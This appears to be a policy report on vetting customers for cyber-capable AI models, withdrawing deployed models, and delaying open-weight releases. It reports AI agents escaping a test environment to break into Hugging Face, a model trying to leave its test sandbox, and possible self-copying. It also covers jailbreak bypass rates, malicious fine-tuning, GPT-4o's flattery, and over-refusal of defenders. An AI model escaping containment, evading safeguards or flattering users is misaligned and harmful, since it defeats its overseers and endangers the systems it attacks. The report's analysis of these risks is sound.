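The developer then has to monitor whether a customer's use still fits the purpose it was approved for. A company approved to review its own code shouldn't be probing a stranger's network. Automated monitoring is cheap enough to cover every request, but it makes mistakes, and human reviewers are slow and may see confidential work. OpenAI officials say GPT-6 Cyber has additional identity and account-security requirements, more monitoring for rule-breaking, and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a user requests high-risk actions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better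 performance — and safety guardrails*).

Some of that monitoring is meant to catch misbehavior by the model rather than the customer. An honest customer can give an AI agent a legitimate task, and the agent may attack something outside that task. Help Net Security reports that in one test GPT-6 Cyber left an off-limits service alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions, and every time with them. That is a good result, but the failures without those instructions still amount to seven in every 10,000 tests, and no identity check would catch them.

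Verification also goes out of date when staff leave, companies change owners or a model becomes more capable. A developer can recheck everyone on a fixed schedule, which wastes effort on customers who haven't changed, or wait for a trigger such as a change of owner, which it may not hear about. OpenAI combined a trigger with a deadline. When it tightened its rules for individuals, it gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security requirements or lose Daybreak access.

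### Removal and the accounts that come back

A developer can suspend an account while it investigates or close it immediately. Suspension is fairer to someone who has done nothing wrong, but immediate closure may be necessary if an attack is under way. Either measure does little to cut off a customer who has another account or can open a new one.

Removal therefore depends on the records made in the earlier steps. The developer has to recognise that two accounts belong to one person, or that a new applicant has the same owner as a company it banned. It must also keep some of those records after a customer has gone, so that it can recognise them if they return.

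The clearest evidence comes from distillation by competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, so they warrant some caution.

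On average, that is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might make. The exchanges become suspicious only when somebody connects the accounts, so an investigator who looked at one account at a time could easily miss the pattern. Closing one account would have removed about one 24,000th of the operation. How much such copying helps competitors catch up is a separate question, but the problem does not seem to be going away. In November, CNA reported that OpenAI was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups seeking to distil its models.

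Those accounts were mostly a problem of general access. A small vetted group is easier to check, but access can still pass from an approved organisation to people nobody has approved. Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations when Bloomberg reported, in April 2026, that a handful of unauthorised users had reached it through an outside vendor's environment. One of them reportedly worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating the report.

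A developer can verify an organisation's identity correctly and still have access leak, because the organisation may have hundreds of staff and contractors, any of whom might share access with a friend or leak it over a grievance. The developer can ask a partner to name every user, give each one a separate login and report departures. Large partners will find this tedious, but without it the developer must either tolerate a leak or cut off the whole partner.

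Developers could also share lists of banned customers, so that someone OpenAI bans can't just move to Anthropic. But then one company's mistake could shut an innocent customer out of several leading models. Customers on a shared list would need a way to appeal, and each developer should see the reason for a ban before copying it.

### Defenders the checks turn away

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face, whose investigators then needed to reverse-engineer what had happened. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged this work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

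Hugging Face was the victim and is one of the easiest companies in AI to identify, but a filter based only on the request can't account for either fact. The investigators were lucky to have usable open-weight models and the skill to run them, which a hospital in the same position might not have.

The case is a strong argument for verifying defenders before they need help, because a week-long review is useless to someone whose network is under attack today. Developers could also give organisations emergency access for a day or two, limited to tasks such as analysing malware, if a national cybersecurity agency confirms that they are under attack. Attackers might pose as victims, so someone would have to be available at night to take calls and check.

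Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders, not only Hugging Face, were experiencing high refusal rates across frontier models. Daybreak was partly a response to this. But according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

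OpenAI's own test supports the complaint for advanced work, since Blue barely raised the completion rate. However, the test used the kind of requests that OpenAI intends for Red, so it provides little evidence about how useful Blue is for reviewing code or responding to an incident. Independent researchers have a bigger problem because they can't apply for Red as individuals, even though they may need to build a working attack to convince a software company that a flaw is serious.

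Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on the latest models. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until then, Blue customers have to choose between a newer model and one that refuses less.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, CBS News reports. The companies were opposing a ban on open weights, and some of them have a commercial interest in open weights, but their point applies equally to a closed model that refuses too much.

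Developers have a reason to underestimate the harm of refusing legitimate applicants. If an approved customer attacks a power company, people will ask who approved it, but probably nobody will know if a refused researcher would have found the flaw that let the attacker in. A developer could correct for this by publishing how many applicants it refuses and how long decisions take, and by having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of refusals.

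### An example with 10,000 applicants

This example uses invented rates to show the trade-off between admitting malicious applicants and refusing legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 100 intend to misuse the model and 9,900 are legitimate defenders. A looser check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the defenders. A stricter check stops 98% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 20% of the defenders.

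| Result | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants approved | 10 | 2 |
| Defenders refused | 495 | 1,980 |
| Share of all refusals that are mistakes | 85% | 95% |
| Malicious applicants approved if each can try three times | 27 | 6 |

Under both checks, most of the people refused are defenders, because the great majority of applicants are defenders. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is dangerous, and developers shouldn't treat it as grounds for a ban.

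The stricter check keeps out eight more malicious applicants but also refuses 1,485 more defenders, or about 186 for each additional attacker it stops. This tradeoff would be absurd for a model that explains error messages, but may be reasonable for one that can break into a widely used operating system. This difference is the main argument for tiers, since a developer can use the looser check for Blue and the stricter one for Red.

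The last row assumes that a malicious applicant can return under a new name and that each attempt has the same chance of success. With the looser check, the chance of getting in at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the developer can recognise and stop returning applicants, the number of malicious applicants approved falls from 27 to 10 without refusing any more defenders. Moving to the stricter check instead would reduce it from 27 to 6, but would refuse another 1,485 defenders. Tracing accounts therefore looks like a much better first step than asking tougher questions, although the example leaves out the cost of tracing and the defenders who would get in by reapplying.

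### Privacy, small organisations and foreign users

Under know-your-customer (KYC) checks, users give an AI developer their identity documents and let it monitor their work. Security researchers' work may include details of unpatched vulnerabilities, so a leak from the developer could do more harm than the misuse the checks are meant to prevent. The developer might also use the data for other purposes.

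OpenAI met this objection in the autumn of 2026. Johnson reports that the company told members it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the data collected for safety would be used only to prevent abuse.

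That is a reasonable distinction, but customers have to take OpenAI's word for it. Contracts could strengthen it by limiting how long the developer keeps session data, who may read it and what the developer may use it for. An outside verifier could also hold the identity documents and give the developer only confirmation that the person passed and a code for recognising them if they apply again. Monitoring would still be needed, and some researchers will reasonably prefer to run an open-weight model on their own computer.

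Small organisations find the same requirements harder to meet than large ones. A bank already has single sign-on, fixed network addresses and someone to fill in forms, while a three-person security firm may have none of these. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, individual Blue users in a Business or Team workspace must still meet the security requirements, so each of the three would need a hardware key.

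The keys cost little, and it would be hard to justify letting small firms use a dangerous model with weaker account security. Helping them with the other costs is more useful. The Vanguard USA reports a $1 billion OpenAI initiative to support security professionals in the programme who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* also describes partners that use the company's most advanced cyber models on behalf of their customers. A small hospital could benefit from the models through such a partner without passing the checks for Red, but an independent researcher needs to use the model directly.

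Relaxing checks for small applicants is risky. Anthropic said in its February account that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had most often exploited those routes. Universities, professional associations and the maintainers of well-known open-source projects could instead vouch for people they know. Those who vouched carelessly would need to lose that privilege.

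An American company may also be unable to read foreign users' documents or check their country's company register. Some users may be excluded whatever their record, as happened when a US order based on nationality led Anthropic to take two models offline. Excluding a hostile government's employees can be justified, but a researcher in Kenya or Brazil may maintain software that American hospitals use, and refusing that person leaves the hospitals less safe. Local verification companies and friendly governments' cybersecurity agencies could do the checks that a distant developer cannot, if the developer's government allows the developer to accept the results.

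## Withdrawing access from a model in use

A developer that knows who its users are can withdraw access from a few without affecting the rest. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out how, using methods cybersecurity teams developed for responding to break-ins. They divide the possible measures into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its permitted uses, and shutdown.

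A model that passed its tests may still need one of these measures, because the tests may have missed something. The model may also become unsafe after its release, even if the developer changes nothing, because people may find ways to do more with it. For example, they may connect it to other software or let it work through long tasks on its own.

### From one account to the whole model

| Measure | What would trigger it | How long it takes | Whom it harms |
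|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a user | One account asks for working malware | Minutes, once someone has identified the account | That user and anyone who shares the account |
| Lower usage limits | Large-scale misuse through many accounts | Minutes | Heavy users and products that send many requests |
| Block a capability | A jailbreak that exposes one dangerous skill | Minutes to turn off a feature, days or weeks to train a new filter | People with a legitimate use for that skill |
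| Move a tier back | Serious misuse by people the developer can't identify | Hours, if a list of users to keep already exists | Everyone outside the smaller group |
| Return to an earlier model | A fault that only the new version has | About a day, if the old version is ready to run | Customers whose products rely on the new version |
| Shut the model down | Continuing harm with an unknown cause | Minutes to hours | All users, and the people their products serve |

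These times are rough, and they assume that the developer has prepared.

Suspending a user is the easiest measure, and it works well when the misuse comes from accounts the developer can recognise. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Closing the account stops the work, unless the person has already finished the design and shared it. But the model could still produce the same design for someone else, so the developer also has to fix the underlying problem.

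Lower usage limits help when the developer can see misuse but doesn't yet know who is behind it. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company raises the number of requests that customers can make per hour. This makes AI agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits. Usage limits do little against misuse that needs only one good answer, since the attacker can wait for it.

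A developer can block a capability by turning off a feature, such as fine-tuning or web browsing, or by filtering requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filters on Fable 5 block harmful cybersecurity requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak may only unlock answers that were harmless anyway. But it also blocks ordinary programming requests that look a little like hacking.

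Developers should tell users what they have blocked. The day after Fable 5's release, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits make it harder for attackers to learn what triggers them, but a legitimate user who gets a poor answer may trust it, or waste hours looking for their own mistake. By the end of June, Anthropic was promising to tell users when it blocked a request to Fable 5, and to send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

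Moving back a tier limits access to a list of chosen users, whose accounts then become more attractive to attackers. In another of the invented cases, a company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides to shut everyone out because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Returning to an earlier model makes sense when the fault is new. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had started to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and said the rollback took about 24 hours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing the previous version too if it might have the same fault.

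A shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the computers that run it, or destroying its weights. Taking it off the market is usually enough, and destroying the weights would make it harder to investigate what went wrong. A shutdown affects people who may never have heard of the model, such as patients whose clinic uses it to book appointments.

### Triggers and the people who act on them

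O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering more answers, and a high threshold for severe ones, such as a shutdown. If alerts are too frequent, staff will start to ignore them, or the developer will keep cutting off customers for no reason.

Some failures happen too fast for people to meet and decide how to respond. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Developers can therefore let software apply some measures automatically and leave the rest to people. In a third invented case, a model starts giving answers that have nothing to do with users' questions. Once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the system cuts off everyone except a small set of essential users. The problem continues for those users, and by 5 am the security team has concluded that someone is hacking the service.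 The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team checks the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

The head of the security team can withdraw access only if the plan gives them that authority beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. As with pausing a release, starting an emergency measure should require less agreement than undoing it. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns to use, ideally with outsiders involved.

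Developers and governments may also disagree about how serious a problem is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It proposes scoring how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use in a minute would score high on the last two measures, but if it unlocks only one fairly harmless skill, a better filter would be a more reasonable response than a shutdown.

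### What has to exist beforehand

All these measures depend on the model running only where the developer can stop it. If someone has stolen the weights, they can keep running the model after the developer has shut it down for honest customers. A developer can make theft harder by encrypting the stored weights, letting very few employees copy them, and capping how much data can leave the servers. The cap helps because a large model's weights are an enormous file, so copying them out at a limited rate takes a long time. O'Brien and colleagues also consider the possibility of a model copying itself to other computers without permission, in which case its developer would probably have no control over the copies.

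Some customers want a model installed on their own machines, often because their data is confidential. A company that wants to still be able to withdraw a model has to turn these customers down or give them only a model it is willing to lose control of.

Cloud partners are a more common complication, because they may host the model and sell access to it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of every company that hosts the model or has full access to it, and require partners that hold the weights to comply when the developer withdraws the model. The developer also needs someone at each partner who can act at night or on a weekend.

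Contracts with customers should allow for withdrawal too. Service contracts often guarantee a minimum uptime, and a developer that owes money for every hour of downtime has a reason to switch a dangerous model back on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, refunds agreed in advance, and terms that require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Customers need to test it, because an older model may not accept inputs as long as those their product sends.

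Finally, staff have to rehearse the plan. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training for likely emergencies, for rare but disastrous ones, and for problems nobody has identified in advance. A developer could also withdraw a model from its own employees for an hour without warning. This would annoy them, but it would probably reveal forgotten products that still depend on the model and emergency contacts who have left the company.

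### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models almost immediately. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but left its other models running.

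Anthropic also had to stop its cloud partners from offering the models. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express's *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that both models were off for all customers by the next day. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known case of the United States using export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

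Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Berker (2026), in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*, put their number at around 100, including government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 18 days after it went offline. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

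Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening and by the next day had shut down its most advanced models for customers around the world. Restoring access took far longer because it depended on negotiations with the government and on a new filter.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but conversation records don't show a user's nationality. Checking account holders' identities would not have solved this either. National Law Review points out that requests can reach a model through a company's internal tools or automated agents, so the account holder may not be the person using it.

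Selective withdrawal is much easier when it follows distinctions that the developer has already recorded. When access to Mythos 5 was partly restored, the government approved whole organisations, and their foreign employees could use the model without an export licence, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). A source told Reuters that many of the approved companies were already in Project Glasswing, so Anthropic knew who they were. This approach was more practical than asking every user for a passport in case another withdrawal order arrives, which would be very intrusive for such an unlikely event.

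### A government's reasons for withdrawal

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work that other models could also do.

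Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic says testers from CAISI, the government's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

On this evidence, the order looks disproportionate. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish. Reuters reported that the administration was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. Officials with that worry might well want to act before engineers agreed on how serious the jailbreak was.

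The two sides also had a history of conflict. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing the company, but outsiders had no published reasons to check that suspicion against.

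The partial return raised a similar problem. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the approved companies or why it had excluded others. Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

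If a developer keeps the ability to withdraw a model, its government can therefore order it to do so. This is useful if the government is right about the danger, but the developer may have little time to object to a mistaken order. After the June shutdown, Anthropic agreed to give officials more early access to its models and safeguards, which may prevent some disputes but also involves the government more in its release decisions.

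### What customers lost

The website The State of AI reports that sessions already in progress failed, that new requests went to a weaker model, and that paying companies lost access at the same time as free users. Some customers may have barely noticed. Cosmic, which sells content management software, claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every customer's agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Cosmic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout.

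Opus 4.8 was a weaker substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Approved cyber defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and others for longer. They could have spent that time using it to repair weaknesses in their own systems.

Both models were only three days old when Anthropic disabled them, so few customers had probably built much on them. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down for toxic output after 16 hours, before other products depended on it. An order against a model that had been in wide use for a year would do much more damage.

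### GPT-4o's removal and return

Customers can also become attached to a model for reasons that have little to do with business. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without warning, though developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI mainly wanted to make ChatGPT simpler and had not discovered a new danger in GPT-4o.

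Many users missed GPT-4o's warmer style, and some had come to treat it as a friend or companion. They protested immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and it returned within a week. He later acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons could face the same pressure. Some of what GPT-4o users missed was probably close to the flattery that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. If a model harms people by encouraging them to rely on it, the users it harms most may also be the most determined to keep it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether a withdrawal was right, though a company losing subscribers may find it hard to ignore.

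OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day. Waiting until most users had moved on was a gentler way to retire an ageing product, but a developer can't wait six months to withdraw a dangerous model.

### Dependence on a service that can end

Businesses have good reason to worry about building on a model they might lose. A German manufacturer could pay its bills, follow every rule and still lose Fable 5 because of a letter from the US government, while an open-weight model running on its own computers would keep working. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* covers this risk for companies that use AI in customer service.

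Customers' dependence on a model is also bad for safety. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as more products rely on them. The developer loses money and reputation during an outage, and its customers may move to a less careful competitor. Helping customers cope without a model therefore makes it easier to withdraw the model when necessary.

When a developer retires a model for commercial reasons, the simplest way to help customers is to give them notice, so that they have time to test a replacement. In an emergency, advance notice could be harmful, because attackers would rush to get what they wanted before the deadline. The developer can still explain straight away what has happened and say which models remain available. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting customers in safety-critical fields first.

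A fallback is useful only if it remains available when the main model is withdrawn. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback in June because the order covered only two models. An order covering everything Anthropic offered would have removed it too. A hospital or power company should therefore have a fallback from another developer, or an open-weight model it can run itself, even if the fallback is noticeably worse.

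Customers can also take simpler precautions. National Law Review warned that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model might be particularly affected, and suggested checking model names, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. After Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless the customers chose to switch back. That seems wise, since a model that has just returned may be withdrawn again.

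Publishing the reasons for a withdrawal would help customers judge how long the interruption might last and whether to challenge it. The developer or government could say who ordered the withdrawal, what kind of danger they had found, how serious they thought it was and what would have to change before the model could return. They could leave out the details of a jailbreak until the developer had fixed it. If the US government had done this in June, Anthropic's customers could have planned around the order, even if they still disagreed with it.

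These measures don't fully answer the manufacturer's complaint, because notice and explanations don't keep a production line running and a fallback costs money to maintain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share some of the losses through a common fund, similar to shipowners' insurance clubs. Their fund would compensate the developers that withdraw models, though, so customers would need a separate arrangement. Until they have one, a foreign company may reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody else can switch off.

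## Holding back the weights before an open release

A developer can offer a model through its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights. This closed period is the developer's last chance to find a serious problem while it can still withdraw the model.

Before releasing the weights, the developer can observe how people use the model. Seeing little misuse during this preview is weaker evidence of low risk than it would be for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because anyone who plans to misuse the model can avoid the monitoring by waiting for the weights.

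The developer can also test the model without its safeguards, since attackers will be able to remove them after release. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can warn the people who maintain the affected software, so they have some time to fix it.

Finally, the developer can decide not to publish the weights, though it can easily give up this option by accident. In 2026, Z.AI and the French developer Mistral both withheld weights at first, but made cancelling the release harder by telling customers at launch when to expect them.

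### Testing the most dangerous version

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which the company had planned for the following week. He said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it couldn't pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the two models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later.

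OpenAI also published a study by Eric Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. The researchers used "malicious fine-tuning", which means they trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web as it worked on them. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

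The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models but did not advance the frontier by much.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

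The study gave OpenAI two reasons to release the weights of gpt-oss. If the most dangerous version of it that anyone can make is weaker than o3, and o3 is below the danger threshold, that version is below the threshold too. And if similar open models already exist, withholding gpt-oss would keep little from an attacker.

The first reason depends on OpenAI's researchers being at least as good at making the model dangerous as any future attacker, who may have better methods and years to try them. The second reason would also have justified releasing a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. The study is still much better evidence than a test of gpt-oss with its safeguards on, from which OpenAI would have learned very little about what people could do with the weights.

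Later work mostly suggests that the worst case is worse than it first appeared. Tse and colleagues want developers to test more than fine-tuning, because attackers can also edit the weights directly, merge the model with another or interfere with its internal processing as it runs. They cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The difference in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards also grows as models get larger.

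Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models corrected afterwards, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. An attacker can still supply the filtered information in a document or through a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers the problem during a closed period would have to retrain the model.

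In a thesis, Zhang argues that developers often don't specify what kind of attacker they are testing against. Zhang suggests recording the assumed attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. If two people with a week of computing time fail to make a model dangerous, the developer learns little about what a well-funded group could do in a year.

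However, Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which people with no skill can then download. Developers should therefore assume that someone very capable will remove the safeguards. Zhang's profiles are more useful for judging what happens next, such as whether a group that gets instructions for making a pathogen has the laboratory and training to follow them.

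### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, giving access first to its security partners. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained the model to find software flaws, but Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected.

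The partners had the model to themselves for five days at most. Z.AI opened the API to general customers on 19 August and planned to publish the weights on 28 August, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face that day, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site. The article also says that an announced date had passed, but 28 August was exactly two weeks after the launch, so Z.AI seems to have kept to its schedule.

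What changed during those two weeks is harder to establish. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so the screening and monitoring did little to make publication safer.

KIberblick accepts that Z.AI strengthened the model but notes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. The model card gives many capability scores but no results from safety tests. The card's score for finding known software flaws is the same 84.5% that Z.AI announced at launch, and another result is dated 14 August. Readers therefore can't tell whether Z.AI repeated its tests on the final weights, or whether those weights differ from the ones its partners examined.

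After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, though the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. If the techniques were that simple, Z.AI could probably have tried them before 28 August.

Under an unusual condition in the licence, a company that hosts models for other people and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This could give Z.AI some influence over the largest cloud companies, but it won't stop criminals, who will ignore the licence.

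Z.AI still deserves some credit for the delay, which sets a precedent that other developers can improve on. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge Z.AI was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a neutral observer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. A developer that intends to publish its weights can only restrict access temporarily, so it needs to learn much more from the restrictions while they last.

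### Mistral Large 4, October 2026

Mistral opened a preview of its Large 4 model through its API on 6 October and promised the weights for 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe’s Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China’s lead*). Developers, cybersecurity firms and government agencies were to receive a version with fewer restrictions and more hacking features than the public one. This was a good use of partners, because their version was closer to what an attacker would have after publication. But it may still be less dangerous than a model trained specifically for attacks.

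Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said the model had already tried to go beyond its test environment during testing, and that the company had expected and prevented this. Mistral can contain the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads it has to build their own containment.

Mistral began previewing Large 4 on 6 October, while it was still training the model by reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes the company as saying that the training run was "still in flight". Mistral trained the model for three more weeks, partly in response to customers' feedback, so the weights it published were different from the ones people had used when the preview began. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the published weights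 were on Hugging Face by 29 October.

The table compares the two versions. The preview's scores on CyberGym-E2E and the Cyber Index come from *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* in Tom's Hardware. Stanciuc gives the published model's CyberGym-E2E score, and Mistral reports the rest.

| Test | Preview | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming through a command line) | 28% | 41% |
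| CyberGym-E2E (finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws) | 82% | 79% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (three security tests combined) | 50 | 51 |
| Refusal of harmful hacking requests | 95% | 97% |

The further training raised the programming score by nearly half. The CyberGym-E2E score fell slightly, possibly by chance. Nobody could have predicted either result from the preview alone.

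Evidence from a preview doesn't automatically apply to the final model, because further training changes the weights. Training that makes a model better at long programming tasks may also make it better at hacking, which involves a lot of programming. It can also unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. For example, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

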